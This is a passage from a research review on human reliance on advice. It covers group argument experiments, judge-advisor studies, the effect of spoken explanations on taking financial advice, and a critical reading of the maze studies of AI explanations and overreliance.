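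An experiment with 151 French ten-year-olds gives better evidence of learning. The children solved arithmetic problems alone, discussed two of them in groups, and heard the experimenter explain a third. They later tried new versions on their own. Children whose group discussion had included the right answer, including those who already knew it, solved the new version 44–63% of the time, depending on the problem. After the experimenter's explanation, the figures were 55–57%, and the differences between discussion and explanation were not significant. Children may therefore learn about as much from a classmate's argument as from an adult's explanation, at least when someone in the group has the right answer.

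### Larger groups and chains of people

The correct answer can also prevail in much larger groups. Claidière and colleagues tested 226 first-year students at Lyon in twelve groups that averaged 19 people. Everyone first worked alone for about five minutes on the bat-and-ball problem and the Paul and Linda problem. In half of the groups, students then discussed their answers with the people sitting around them, while in the other half they could look at their neighbours' answers but not talk.

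Correct answers spread quickly in the groups that talked, even when few people had them at first (2 of 14 in one group and 3 of 24 in another). In the silent groups, seeing other people's answers didn't speed up improvement. But one group that talked had nobody with the right answer when the discussion began, and it stayed wrong to the end.

For an answer to spread through a group this way, people who have just been persuaded must be able to persuade others. Claidière and colleagues tested this with 423 people online. Participants read an argument for "Yes" from someone in the previous round, then wrote an argument for their own final answer. The researchers passed on arguments from people who had started out wrong and now gave a complete, correct justification. After eight rounds, the arguments were as persuasive as at the start. People had often rewritten them at greater length, which suggests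 they were reconstructing the reasoning rather than repeating it from memory.

A simple model from the same paper helps show why a discussion works better than a single written argument. In each generation, 10% of people find the correct argument alone. Everyone else hears one argument from the previous generation and, if it is correct, has a probability *t* of accepting it and being able to pass it on. The share of people with the correct argument, *p*, settles where *p* = 0.1 + 0.9*tp*, which gives *p* = 0.1/(1 − 0.9*t*). If *t* is 50%, 18% of people end up right. If everyone instead hears three arguments, and hearing one or more correct ones gives a single chance *t* of being persuaded, the share is about half. The model assumes that wrong arguments never persuade people who are right, which matches these puzzles but would be dangerous to assume about most other subjects.

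### Conversation compared with a written counterargument

In *Cicero*, the crowdsourcing experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues cite, Chen and colleagues compared live chat with written arguments. For the written arguments, they rebuilt the procedure of an earlier system called MicroTalk, which showed workers a justification that someone else had written for the opposite answer, then let them reconsider.

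In the task about where people had lived, the rules were easy to misapply. For example, workers could assume that someone who held national office lived in that country, but not that a city official lived in the city. Accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points among workers who discussed their answers and by 6.8 points among those who read a written counterargument (p = 0.014). Discussions took an average of 225 seconds, compared with 14 for written counterarguments, partly because workers had to wait for replies.

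The transcripts give some idea of what workers did with the extra time. They told their partners why a particular answer was wrong, asked them to explain it, and replied to the explanation. Chen and colleagues classified why workers changed their answers on this task. They judged that an argument had convinced the worker in 79% of cases, and that the worker had learned something about the rules in another 18%.

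Accuracy rose even more in the word-matching task, from 66.7% to 98.8%. Twelve workers answered seven questions each, so the number of right answers rose from 56 to 83 out of 84. The task was to choose a word that fit some clues but not others. With "suit" and "tie" as clues to match and "corporation" and "speed" as clues to avoid, "card" is a better choice than "business" or "knot".

That result is weaker evidence for the effect of argument than it appears. There was no comparison group, and two thirds of the answers were right at the start. Workers could meet several partners who disagreed with them, and those who met someone with a wrong answer would often be defending the right one. A worker who gave in after enough disagreement would usually have ended up right. This objection doesn't apply to the Paul and Linda groups, where most people started out wrong.

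The samples were also small. On the sentence task, 38 workers took part in discussions and 12 read written counterarguments. All of them had trained for the task, and every discussion was between workers who disagreed. People who consult an adviser are usually less prepared and may have no answer of their own to defend.

The benefit may not have extended beyond the questions the workers discussed. On new sentences, workers scored 73.9% after discussions, 69.3% after written counterarguments and 66.7% with neither, but these differences were not significant.

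### Where the truth does not win

Trouche and colleagues deliberately chose problems on which arguments were likely to matter most, so their experiments show that people *can* tell good arguments from bad ones, but not that they usually do. One of the problems they gave to the ten-year-olds shows how easily the correct answer can fail to prevail.

In one problem, a stamp collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20. The tempting wrong answer is €10, because buying the stamp back for €10 more than it sold for feels like a loss that cancels the first gain. Of the 13 groups where at least one child had the right answer, only 8 settled on it, compared with 14 of 15 on the other two problems. Confidence also mattered more on this problem. When the most confident child was wrong, the group settled on the right answer in 4 of 7 cases,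 compared with 11 of 12 on the other problems.

The children who were right had done the sums properly. Trouche and colleagues suggest that these children couldn't explain what was wrong with the tempting answer, so a confident classmate could keep defending it. If so, an adviser who can prove the right answer but can't refute the wrong one may lose the argument.

Discussion can even make answers worse. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Levin and Druyan in which children discussed a physics problem that required them to distinguish ordinary speed from angular speed. The children probably didn't have that concept, and they could give sensible reasons for the wrong answer, so groups did worse than individuals.

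Massolo and colleagues found a related problem when they asked 239 Argentinian students, alone or in groups, whether the conclusions of short arguments followed from their premises. Groups did better than individuals on valid arguments (81% correct against 68%), but not on invalid ones. When an invalid argument had a believable conclusion, such as "some writers are not famous women", groups did worse (about 50% correct against 61%).

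A likely reason is that people can show that an argument is valid by working through its steps, but to show that one is invalid, someone has to think of a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. People have little reason to look for such a case when the conclusion is believable. The finding is less certain than its p-value of 0.014 suggests, because the analysis counted all 120 group members separately even though each group gave a single agreed answer. But a follow-up with 115 students also found that groups improved only on the valid arguments. This is a problem for the critics, because avoiding overreliance requires noticing when a plausible conclusion doesn't follow.

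Correct answers can also spread without discussion. Maciejovsky and Budescu replaced group discussion of the Wason task with competitive auctions, and participants learned just as much. The researchers attribute this to pooled information and feedback from payoffs. So an improvement in a group's answers does not prove that arguments caused it.

People seem to have poor intuitions about how much discussion helps reasoning. In six studies reported in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to estimate how well individuals and groups would do on the Wason task. Every sample underestimated the benefit, including a sample of psychologists of reasoning.

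Reasons seem to persuade less well when they concern the adviser's record than when they concern the problem itself. In *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* (2019), Mercier and colleagues gave people in the United States and Japan a perceptual task. Most participants adopted an expert's surprising answer after seeing for themselves that the expert deserved their trust, but only a minority of them mentioned this expertise when they tried to persuade someone else. Other participants read an argument that an adviser had been right on all nine earlier questions and would probably be right again. This was a good argument, but they could not check the record, and they deferred significantly less than people who had seen the evidence first-hand.

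## When a human adviser's reasons do not help

Listeners can check the answer to a logic puzzle once someone explains it. But much of the advice people seek concerns decisions such as launching a product or choosing an investment, where even a good reason may not settle the matter. Most research on such advice measures how far people follow it, which doesn't show whether it improves their decisions.

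### How far people move towards advice

In judge-advisor experiments with numerical estimates, the weight of advice measures how far the judge moves towards the adviser's estimate. A judge who first says 100, hears 140 and settles on 112 has moved 12 of a possible 40, which is a weight of 0.3.

That shift is about normal. *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller) puts the usual shift at 30–35%, and *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) puts it at 20–30%. If the judge and the adviser are equally good, a weight of 0.5 would usually be better, because averaging two independent estimates cancels some of the error. If the true value is 125, for example, the judge's first estimate is off by 25 and the adviser's by 15. Their average is off by 5, but the judge's final answer of 112 is off by 13.

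Psychologists call this tendency egocentric discounting. Yaniv and Kleinberger proposed that it arises because judges know the reasons for their own opinion but can't see the adviser's. If so, an adviser who gives reasons should have more influence.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested this explanation by misleading people about which opinion was their own. Participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw another person's answers and could revise their own. On one or two questions, the researchers showed participants a false "previous answer" and presented their real first answer as the advice. People who remembered their reasons for that first answer should have preferred it, giving a weight of advice above 0.5.

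In four experiments with 50–100 people each, the weight on these questions was only 0.22–0.39, excluding the 16–32% of participants who said they had noticed the switch. Participants favoured whichever answer they believed was theirs. On the ordinary questions, people gave the advice a weight of only 0.16–0.23, even though it was correct.

So people discount advice even when they have no better access to the reasons for the opinion they prefer. The researchers suggest that people are cautious by default about what others say, and that trust or a strong argument can overcome this caution. But participants may have had few reasons for their guesses about life expectancy. The result also leaves open whether hearing an adviser's reasons would make a difference, and the paper cites several experiments in which exchanging arguments made people discount advice less.

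This caution seems to depend on already having an opinion. According to the same paper, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel found that people who had not yet formed their own view used advice in a largely unbiased way. Experiments that ask people for their own answer first may therefore find more resistance to advice than people show when they consult an adviser before forming a view.

### Advice from the gut and advice from data

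In her 2010 dissertation, *Let Me Give You a Piece of Advice*, Tzioti varied the stated basis for a recommendation and kept the rest the same. Business students played a junior product manager deciding whether to launch a brand of potato chips in Italy. They marked their view on a scale from "definitely a no-go" to "definitely a go", heard three comments from a colleague in favour of the launch, and marked the scale again.

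Some students heard the comments introduced with phrases like "My gut tells me", and others heard them introduced with phrases like "The market research data tell me", although nobody saw any data. A third group heard the comments with no stated basis.

Two further experiments varied whether the colleague was junior or senior. One used the potato chips again, and the other asked students to choose between two films for distribution, a less structured problem. The table gives the average weight of advice.

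| | Intuition | No stated basis | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potato chips, first experiment | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Potato chips, junior colleague | 0.00 | – | 0.30 |
| Potato chips, senior colleague | 0.25 | – | 0.33 |
| Film, junior colleague | 0.28 | – | 0.33 |
| Film, senior colleague | 0.50 | – | 0.31 |

In the first experiment, citing intuition was worse than giving no basis. This counts against the strong version of the heuristic account, according to which anything that has the form of a reason should raise trust. The published version of this work, *The Effect of Intuitive Advice Justification on Advice Taking* (Tzioti, Wierenga and van Osselaer, 2014), concludes that people doubt intuitive advice unless something else, such as the adviser's seniority, suggests that it is accurate.

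The students also gave advice roughly twice as much weight when the colleague cited market research they couldn't see as when the colleague gave no basis. This is sensible if the colleague is honest, since advice based on data is often better than a hunch, but a colleague who had made the research up would be just as persuasive.

The reported p-values appear to be one-sided, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In the usual two-sided test, the two comparisons with "no stated basis" narrowly miss significance (p ≈ 0.07 for each), and so does the test of whether seniority changed the effect of intuition in the film experiment. The evidence for a difference between intuition and analysis in the first experiment is much stronger.

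All three experiments measured only how far people followed the advice. The colleague's recommendation never varied (it was always the launch or the same film), and Tzioti had no right answer to compare the decisions with. The experiments therefore show which reasons people find persuasive, but not whether those reasons helped anyone decide well.

### Confidence as a substitute for reasons

People who can't judge an adviser's reasons may instead rely on how confident the adviser sounds. This is the confidence heuristic, a tendency to treat confidence as a sign of accuracy. According to *Trust is a two way street*, people do this even though confidence is at best weakly related to accuracy, and even when advisers exaggerate their confidence to gain influence. Trouche and colleagues cite Van Swol and Sniezek, among others, as evidence that people making numerical estimates give more weight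 to more confident opinions.

Confidence also matters when the answer can be proved. *The social influence of confidence in group decision making* (Zarnoth and Sniezek, 1997) includes an experiment in which pairs worked on easy mathematical problems. The more confident member was right in 24 of 36 pairs, and the pairs adopted that member's answer in 31. The pairs got between 24 and 29 right, depending on what the other five pairs chose, so discussion added at most five right answers to the 24 they would have got by always following the more confident member.

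Only 12 pairs had a more confident member who was wrong, so the true rate at which such pairs adopt the mistake could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 85%. But Zarnoth and Sniezek also found that confidence predicted influence more strongly on intellective tasks than on judgmental ones. This may be partly because people who have solved a mathematical problem tend to know it, though their analysis suggested that confidence had an effect beyond its link with accuracy.

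Trouche and colleagues describe a similar result from Aramovich and Larson (2013). Group members who alone had the solution but were not very sure of it tended not to speak up, so their arguments often had no chance to persuade the others.

### Learning from advice without reasons

Advice can improve people's judgement even when it is just a number. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) tested whether the estimates people made *before* seeing the advice on each new question became more accurate. In the first experiment, 189 students estimated distances between European capitals. After ten practice questions, some received an earlier participant's estimate, without reasons, on each of the next twenty.

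After students began receiving advice, their first estimates were off by 47% on average, compared with 70% for students who never received any. Seeing the advice on each question lowered the error only slightly more, to 43%. Schultze and colleagues calculate that learning from earlier advice accounted for about 83% of the total benefit. The students had probably learned the rough scale of the answers. For instance, someone whose estimates were always far above the adviser's could lower the next one.

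A few very poor estimators strongly affect these averages. One student's estimates were off by 458% on average, and the students with the largest errors during practice improved the most. Accuracy improved between practice and test for 64% of the advised students, but also for 55% of those without advice.

In a second experiment, 132 students estimated the weights of household objects, and the quality of the adviser varied. Students knew whether their adviser had come first, 31st or last out of 61 people in an earlier test. Their first estimates were off by 84% with the best adviser, 120% with the middle one and 235% with the worst, compared with 199% without advice. The difference between the worst adviser and no advice was not statistically significant.

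When people do better after receiving advice with an explanation, the recommendation alone may have caused the improvement. To measure what the explanation adds, an experiment needs a group that gets the same human advice without the explanation.

### The same answer with and without a spoken reason

Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024) ran that comparison on a large scale in *Explanations*. Unlike the five works that Vasconcelos and colleagues cite, their experiment tests the critics' claim directly, using both right and wrong advice and measuring accuracy.

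In the study, 466 people in the United States answered 15 questions about finance, such as whether savings that earn 2.5% interest will buy more or less after a year of 3% inflation. They recorded a spoken explanation for each answer, typically about 26 seconds long. Speakers could earn a bonus if a listener then answered correctly, so they had no motive to mislead.

Other participants answered the same questions, then learned one speaker's answer and could change their own. On some questions they also heard the speaker's explanation.

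| | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the advice | 55.4% | 55.2% |
| Correct after the advice | 59.5% | 62.7% |
| Switched from a wrong answer to the speaker's right one | 42.8% | 55.8% |
| Switched from a right answer to the speaker's wrong one | 23.1% | 22.9% |

Explanations made people more willing to accept right answers but, on average, no more willing to accept wrong ones. If people were swayed by explanations in general, they would have become more willing to accept both. This is good evidence for the critics' claim that explanations from one person to another can improve decisions, and for the stronger claim that they help people tell good advice from bad.

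But explanations didn't help people reject bad advice. Almost a quarter of those who started with the right answer switched to a stranger's wrong one, with or without an explanation. Almost nobody did so on the arithmetic and logic problems that Trouche and colleagues used.

Graeber and colleagues then tested what listeners were responding to. Telling a new group how confident the speaker was, as a number from 0 to 100, made almost no difference to how often they followed right or wrong answers. This doesn't fit the confidence heuristic very well, although a number may affect people less than a confident tone of voice. Another group, who read transcripts instead of listening, adopted right answers 50.9% of the time, so about 60% of the benefit came from the words alone.

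### Explanations that make wrong answers more persuasive

The average effect on wrong advice was zero because different kinds of explanation had opposite effects. Research assistants classified the arguments in all 6,910 recordings. The table shows how much each kind changed the rate at which people adopted the speaker's answer, compared with hearing the answer alone.

| Best argument in the explanation | When the speaker was right | When the speaker was wrong |
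|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 points | −2.3 points |
| Irrelevant | +4.5 | −10.1 |
| Relevant but fallacious | +12.1 | +4.6 |
| Sound | +18.8 | too rare to measure |

About half of the explanations for wrong answers were relevant but fallacious, and these made people significantly more likely to abandon a right answer. For example, one question asked whether actively managed investment funds earn more than passive ones after fees. They generally don't, but more than half of the explanations for the wrong answer argued that active managers can react quickly to the market. The rate at which people switched to the wrong answer was 32 points higher when they were given that argument. The argument is plausible, and a listener would need to know how funds have performed to see why it fails.

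Explanations with no argument, many of which just restated the question or the answer, are the closest thing here to placebic explanations from a human adviser. They had no significant effect in either direction, which counts against the idea that the mere presence of an explanation builds trust. But this isn't a clean test, because the researchers didn't randomly assign arguments to speakers, and speakers who gave no argument may also have sounded unsure.

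Argument quality explained at most a quarter of the difference between right and wrong advice. Richness, Graeber and colleagues' term for how detailed, structured and thorough an explanation is, explained about 60%. Explanations for right answers were usually richer, so listeners who favoured rich explanations usually ended up with better answers.

In a 2026 version of the paper, Graeber and colleagues report that people imitate richer explanations more, whether the answer is right or wrong. They also varied the richness of the language experimentally and found that richer language increased imitation even when independent readers judged the arguments to be identical.

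This result supports a modest form of the heuristic account. Many listeners seem to have treated detail as a sign of competence, rather than responding to the mere presence of an explanation. This worked because the speakers were honest amateurs, who tend to say more when they know more. It would fail with an adviser who can give a detailed explanation for any answer, as a salesperson or a language model can. Graeber and colleagues note that conspiracy theories are often very detailed.

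Technical language may mislead people in a similar way. Horizons' *Specialist jargon hides trivialities* (2025) describes a study by Lombrozo and a doctoral student with 6,700 participants. Jargon made scientific explanations harder to understand, but it could also make people think they understood them when they did not. The study concerned how people evaluate explanations, not whether they follow advice, so it shows only how a poor explanation might seem good.

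A misleading account can also keep influencing people after it has been corrected. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) found that false stories had a substantial lasting effect on people's beliefs, while false numbers had little or none. Many advisers support their recommendations with stories, though a story is not quite the same as a reason for a recommendation.

Graeber and colleagues cite two experiments in which people did not share the listener's interest in the truth. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) found that viewers failed to detect the lies of people paid to invent a news story on video. Grunewald and colleagues (2024) studied questions where people have a motive to believe one answer, and found that reading others' opinions spread biased beliefs more than seeing only their choices did.

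### Where reasons between people help

The critics' premise that human explanations improve decisions is true of the financial questions, but explanations added only about three percentage points to final accuracy. Graeber and colleagues now write that explanations improve accuracy "somewhat".

The benefit of explanations also depended on the question. Graeber and colleagues measured how much more explanations increased the adoption of right answers than of wrong ones. The difference was largest, at 25.9 points, for a question about compound interest, where a listener can follow the calculation. It was −3.1 points for a question about how volatility affects the value of a call option, which is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. Someone who has never heard of a call option can't easily tell a good explanation from a bad one.

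That fits the view that reasons help when the listener can recognise a correct solution. But the comparison covers only two extremes among 15 questions, and explanations did not help more on questions that more people could already answer.

For open-ended judgements like the potato-chip launch, the experiments show only that some justifications persuade better than others. The premise may hold there too, but how much people follow the advice can't establish that it does.

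Even on the financial questions, explanations reduced underreliance but did not change overreliance. Results were similar for AI advice on used cars, where explanations mainly raised acceptance of correct advice and had no clear effect on acceptance of wrong advice. Overreliance therefore needn't rise when a human adviser gives reasons, but there is little evidence that those reasons make people better at rejecting wrong advice, except on puzzles with a provable answer.

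## The effort of checking as the rival explanation

Comparing an adviser's reasons with the facts takes time and concentration. According to the cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, people defer when that effort isn't worth it, and explanations didn't help in earlier experiments because they didn't make checking any easier.

### Solving, checking or deferring

Someone who receives AI advice can solve the problem alone, check the AI's answer (using an explanation, if there is one), or defer. According to the cost-benefit account, which is based on an idea from behavioural economics, people choose the strategy with the highest subjective utility, which is its value to them minus the effort it takes. They can weigh the two subconsciously.

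Suppose, using invented numbers, that a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one earns nothing, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Deferring then earns 8 points on average and takes no effort. If people who check end up right 95% of the time, checking earns 9.5 points on average, so it is worthwhile only if avoiding the effort is worth less than 1.5 points to them. If a correct answer earns 50 points, deferring earns 40 on average and checking earns 47.5, so the limit rises to 7.5 points.

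| Strategy (illustration) | Chance of being right | Effort | Value if a correct answer earns 10 | Value if it earns 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer | 80% | 0 | 8.0 | 40.0 |
| Check with an easy explanation | 95% | 1 | 8.5 | 46.5 |
| Check with a difficult explanation | 95% | 3 | 6.5 | 44.5 |
| Solve alone | 85% | 4 | 4.5 | 38.5 |

With 10 points at stake, this person checks when the explanation is easy to follow and defers when it is difficult. With 50 points at stake, the person checks in both cases.

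Checking is also less worthwhile when the AI is more accurate. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the most effort worth spending on a 10-point question falls from 1.5 points to 0.5. People should therefore let through a larger share of a more accurate AI's mistakes.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put similar reasoning into a formula. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's answer or works the answer out independently. The person accepts if

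P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one).

With a 95% chance of being right, a reward of 10, no penalty and 1.5 subtracted for effort, the right-hand side is 80%, as in the example. The formula implies that a fully informed, rational person will sometimes follow an AI that is less accurate than they are.

### The maze studies

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people, using the maze task with four possible exits. The easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, the medium ones 25 by 25 and the hard ones 50 by 50. The first three studies shared many participants, who were paid $4 with no bonus for correct answers.

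The first study varied task difficulty. Of its 340 participants, half solved easy and medium mazes and the other half solved only hard ones. Because hard mazes take longer, people in the second group had 15 test mazes instead of 30, and so each saw only three wrong recommendations. Within each half, some people saw just the AI's chosen exit and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. The highlighted route clearly reduced overreliance in the hard mazes, but not in the easy or medium ones.

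The second study varied the difficulty of the explanation. Another 170 people received the AI's route as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right"), which they had to match to the maze step by step. They accepted more wrong answers than the people who had seen highlighted routes.

In the fourth study, 114 participants solved hard mazes, earning $0.01 for each correct answer in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. Half of the participants saw highlighted routes. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher, and also when they saw the route.

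The paper gives no unit for its estimates, but judging by their size, they are almost certainly log odds. The table converts them to odds ratios. For example, if people accepted 20% of wrong answers with a highlighted route, a ratio of 5.7 would mean that they accepted about 59% without a highlighted route.

| Comparison | Ratio of the odds of accepting a wrong answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
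| No explanation vs highlighted route, easy mazes | 1.2 | 0.2–8.8 |
| No explanation vs highlighted route, medium mazes | 2.5 | 0.7–8.0 |
| No explanation vs highlighted route, hard mazes | 5.7 | 2.4–15.8 |
| The same comparison in the bonus study | 11.8 | 5.6–28.8 |
| Written vs highlighted route, medium mazes | 5.1 | 1.7–16.1 |
| Written vs highlighted route, hard mazes | 5.1 | 2.0–13.1 |
| Bonus of $0.01 vs $0.50, hard mazes | 2.5 | 1.5–4.3 |

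The best-supported finding is that a highlighted route reduces overreliance in hard mazes, because it appeared in two separate samples. It refutes the claim that explanations inevitably produce overreliance.

The evidence that the benefit depends on difficulty is much weaker. Vasconcelos and colleagues also predicted a reduction in overreliance for medium mazes and didn't find a clear one, but the interval for medium mazes includes effects larger than the estimate for hard ones. They count the result for easy mazes as confirming their prediction of no difference, although the interval runs from a large increase in overreliance to a large decrease. The easy mazes also left little room for improvement, because the researchers kept only those that all six of their test solvers got right.

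The account also implies that people who enjoy hard thinking find checking less burdensome. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that such people would respond differently to explanations in the hard mazes, but found no evidence that they did.

### Making the mistake conspicuous

The third study was exploratory and tested how far a clearer explanation could reduce overreliance. It added 31 people who solved hard mazes. For 16 of them, the highlighted route stopped where the AI had gone through a wall. For the other 15, the route continued but turned blue after the wall. Nobody in the blue group accepted a wrong answer.

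The result is striking, but it comes from about 45 decisions by 15 people. If each person is treated as one observation, a sample of 15 might include no one who sometimes accepts wrong answers under these conditions, even if as many as 18% of people do.

The blue line is also more like a warning than an explanation, because people who have learned what blue means can reject the answer without following the route. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to agree with an AI if they know it is wrong. That is probably true, but an AI that could mark its own mistakes could avoid making them.

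The ordinary highlighted routes were unusually helpful too, since every wrong one contained a visible mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose such "perfect" explanations so that poor explanations wouldn't confuse the results, and they acknowledge that real systems don't provide them.

A visible route makes a check both easier and more likely to succeed. Some people may have noticed the line crossing a wall without deciding whether a check was worth the effort. The maze studies measured which answers people accepted, not whether they traced the route, so they can't separate willingness to check from the ability to do it.

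### Written directions and mere presence

The most direct evidence on the heuristic account comes from an exploratory analysis in the second study. Vasconcelos and colleagues compared people who saw written directions with people who saw no explanation, and found no difference in overreliance at any level of difficulty. In hard mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 1.1 times as high without the written directions as with them, calculated from other estimates in the paper.

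If the mere presence of an explanation produced trust, the written directions should have increased overreliance, but they did not. The weak version of the heuristic account predicts an increase under conditions close to these. No money depended on participants' answers, and following a long list of turns through a large maze is tedious. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that such explanations "do not act as an additional signal for trust".

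That is reasonable as a description of this experiment, but there are several reasons not to generalize from it:

- The paper reports no interval for the comparison, so a moderate increase in overreliance may still be compatible with the data.
- The researchers recruited the group with written directions after the other groups, so they didn't randomly assign people between them.
- Some people may have used the directions to find mistakes while others found them reassuring, and the two effects could have cancelled out.
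- The researchers had deliberately removed features that might build trust. They called the AI's answers "suggestions", for example, and emphasized that people could reject them.
- Everyone had practised with the AI and seen it make at least one mistake. People without that experience might be easier to impress.

A list of turns such as "left, left, up, right" may also not sound much like a reason. Unlike a statement that an algorithm calculated the best result, it doesn't appeal to the algorithm's competence. So the null result is evidence against the idea that *any* explanation reassures people, but a more impressive one still might.

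### What people would pay for an explanation

The fifth study measured how much people valued the AI's explanations. It adapted a method for measuring how much money people will give up to avoid mental work, which Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) introduced in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* After trying the AI with and without explanations, 76 people chose five times between solving a maze with only the AI's prediction for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for a smaller reward. The smaller reward started at 50 credits and changed after each choice. The researchers subtracted the final offer from 100 to get the value of the explanation.

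The 38 people who compared levels of difficulty valued highlighted routes at 17.0 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones (95% interval 5.2–28.7). The other 38, who solved medium mazes with both kinds of explanation, valued highlighted routes at 18.6 credits more than written ones (9.5–27.8), or about two cents a maze.

These choices support the cost-benefit account more directly than overreliance rates can. Someone who planned to accept the AI's answer without checking would have had no reason to give up money for an explanation, so people who paid for one must have expected to use it, or at least to feel better for having it.

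The amounts themselves are doubtful, however, because the printed rule for changing the offer isn't the binary search that the paper describes. A binary search should lower the offer each time someone accepts it and raise it each time they refuse, by half as much each time. *Make it worth it*, a study of effort in adolescence, used a rule like this. Writing R for the offer, the rule in the maze paper is:

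- If the person chooses the bare prediction, the next offer is (R + 100) ÷ 2.
- If the person chooses the explanation, the next offer is (R + the previous offer) ÷ 2, where the "previous offer" before the first one counts as 0.

The first step works as it should. Someone who takes the explanation for 50 credits next gets an offer of 25. If they accept that too, the offer should fall to 12.5, but the printed rule averages 25 with 50, which raises the offer to 37.5.

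| | Offers for the five choices | Final offer | Recorded value of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the explanation, printed rule | 50, 25, 37.5, 31.3, 34.4 | 32.8 | 67.2 |
| Always takes the explanation, binary search | 50, 25, 12.5, 6.3, 3.1 | 1.6 | 98.4 |
| Takes it for 40 credits or more, printed rule | 50, 25, 62.5, 43.8, 53.1 | 48.4 | 51.6 |
| Takes it for 40 credits or more, binary search | 50, 25, 37.5, 43.8, 40.6 | 39.1 | 60.9 |

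Under the printed rule, nobody's recorded value can exceed 67.2 credits, however much they value explanations. The rule underestimates the value most for people who value explanations most, so it would probably shrink the differences between conditions rather than create them. The finding that people prefer highlighted routes is therefore likely to be correct, but the sizes of the differences may be wrong. The experiment may also have used a correct rule that was misprinted in the paper.

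### Two abandoned studies and the problem of measuring effort

Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues preregistered two others with similar hypotheses. Participants answered questions about one paragraph of Wikipedia text in the easy version and five in the hard version. The explanation highlighted the part of the text that contained the AI's answer.

The predicted effect didn't appear to be large, so the researchers stopped both studies well short of the planned number of participants and didn't report the figures. They suggest that five paragraphs were too easy to skim. In the hard version without explanations, at least 7 of 17 people in one study and 17 of 57 in the other wrote that they had skimmed, scanned or searched the text.

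They also changed the theory. They first thought that explanations would increase the effort an easy task takes, and later decided that explanations merely fail to reduce it. They were right to disclose all this, but the published studies still use a task chosen after a more realistic one had failed to show the effect. Searching a document for an answer is much more like everyday use of AI than solving a maze.

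The skimming explanation is plausible, but nobody measured in advance how much effort the Wikipedia task took with and without the highlights. If researchers decide that a task was too easy only after seeing that explanations didn't help, the effort account can fit any result.

Vasconcelos and colleagues reinterpret earlier experiments in the same way, suggesting that the reviews used by Bansal and colleagues may have been too easy to need an explanation and that the explanations for the law-school questions may have been too complicated. Researchers could test this by timing people as they solve each task alone and as they check an AI's answer, then using the difference to predict where explanations will reduce overreliance.

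The maze results may also depend on small details. In pilot studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that results changed when they added a progress bar, gave the AI a name or stated its accuracy. *WebXAII* (2025) rebuilt the maze protocol in open-source software, which should make the studies easier to repeat, but the purpose was to demonstrate the software rather than to test the findings.

### Cognitive forcing as a change in cost

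Buçinca and colleagues designed cognitive forcing to interrupt fast, automatic thinking, and it reduced overreliance in their experiment on meals. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that it works by changing how much effort is involved. In one passage they suggest that forcing makes the task harder, and in another that it makes deferring take more effort. Only the second suggestion fits their own results, because people in their first maze study overrelied more when the tasks were harder.

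Forcing could reduce the time and effort people save by deferring. If they have to answer before they see the advice, they have to form a view anyway. If the advice takes 30 seconds to appear, deferring no longer saves much time, and they may as well use the wait to think. A similar argument applies to the ten-second pause that Srinivasan and Thomason imposed after a recommendation.

But both accounts predict these results, since a delay also gives people time to override a first impression with slow thinking. The design in which people clicked a button to see the advice fits the effort explanation less well, because a click takes almost no effort, yet this design did not perform significantly differently from the other two.

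Later results suggest that forcing people to think helps only if thinking can lead them to a better answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The cost-benefit account can explain this if participants had no good way to check a prediction about future violence, because making it harder to defer doesn't make checking more accurate. The account also fits the finding that the failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

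The same paper describes an experiment in which showing part of the AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, and showing the complete solution reduced it more. Withholding part of the solution makes people do more of the thinking themselves, so a theory based only on automatic thinking might have predicted that the partial solution would work better. The cost-benefit account predicts the actual result if the complete solution made checking easier.

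*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that too much disruption from forcing functions can increase mental load and reduce both performance and trust. Making it harder to defer to the AI also slows people down when the AI is right.

### Do higher rewards reduce overreliance?

The bonus study is the most direct test of the benefit side of the account, but attempts to reproduce its result have had mixed success. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, did not find the same effect in a more realistic task. They asked crowd workers to judge whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. Some worked without AI assistance, while others saw an AI fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and judgements. They also offered some workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their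 ratings right.

The analysis covered 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was low and its accuracy was about 60%. Among people working alone, those offered the bonus did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1% correct against 61.4%). But the bonus didn't reduce overreliance among people who saw the AI's reasoning and judgements. Even with the bonus, they did significantly worse on those sentences than people who had the bonus but no assistance.

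This is a serious difficulty for the account, because people have a lot to gain from checking an AI that is right 60% of the time. One possible reply is that the bonus was all or nothing, so a worker who expected to score about 70% may have thought it out of reach, whereas each correct maze earned another $0.50. Another is that the participants may not have realized how unreliable the AI was on this particular set of sentences.

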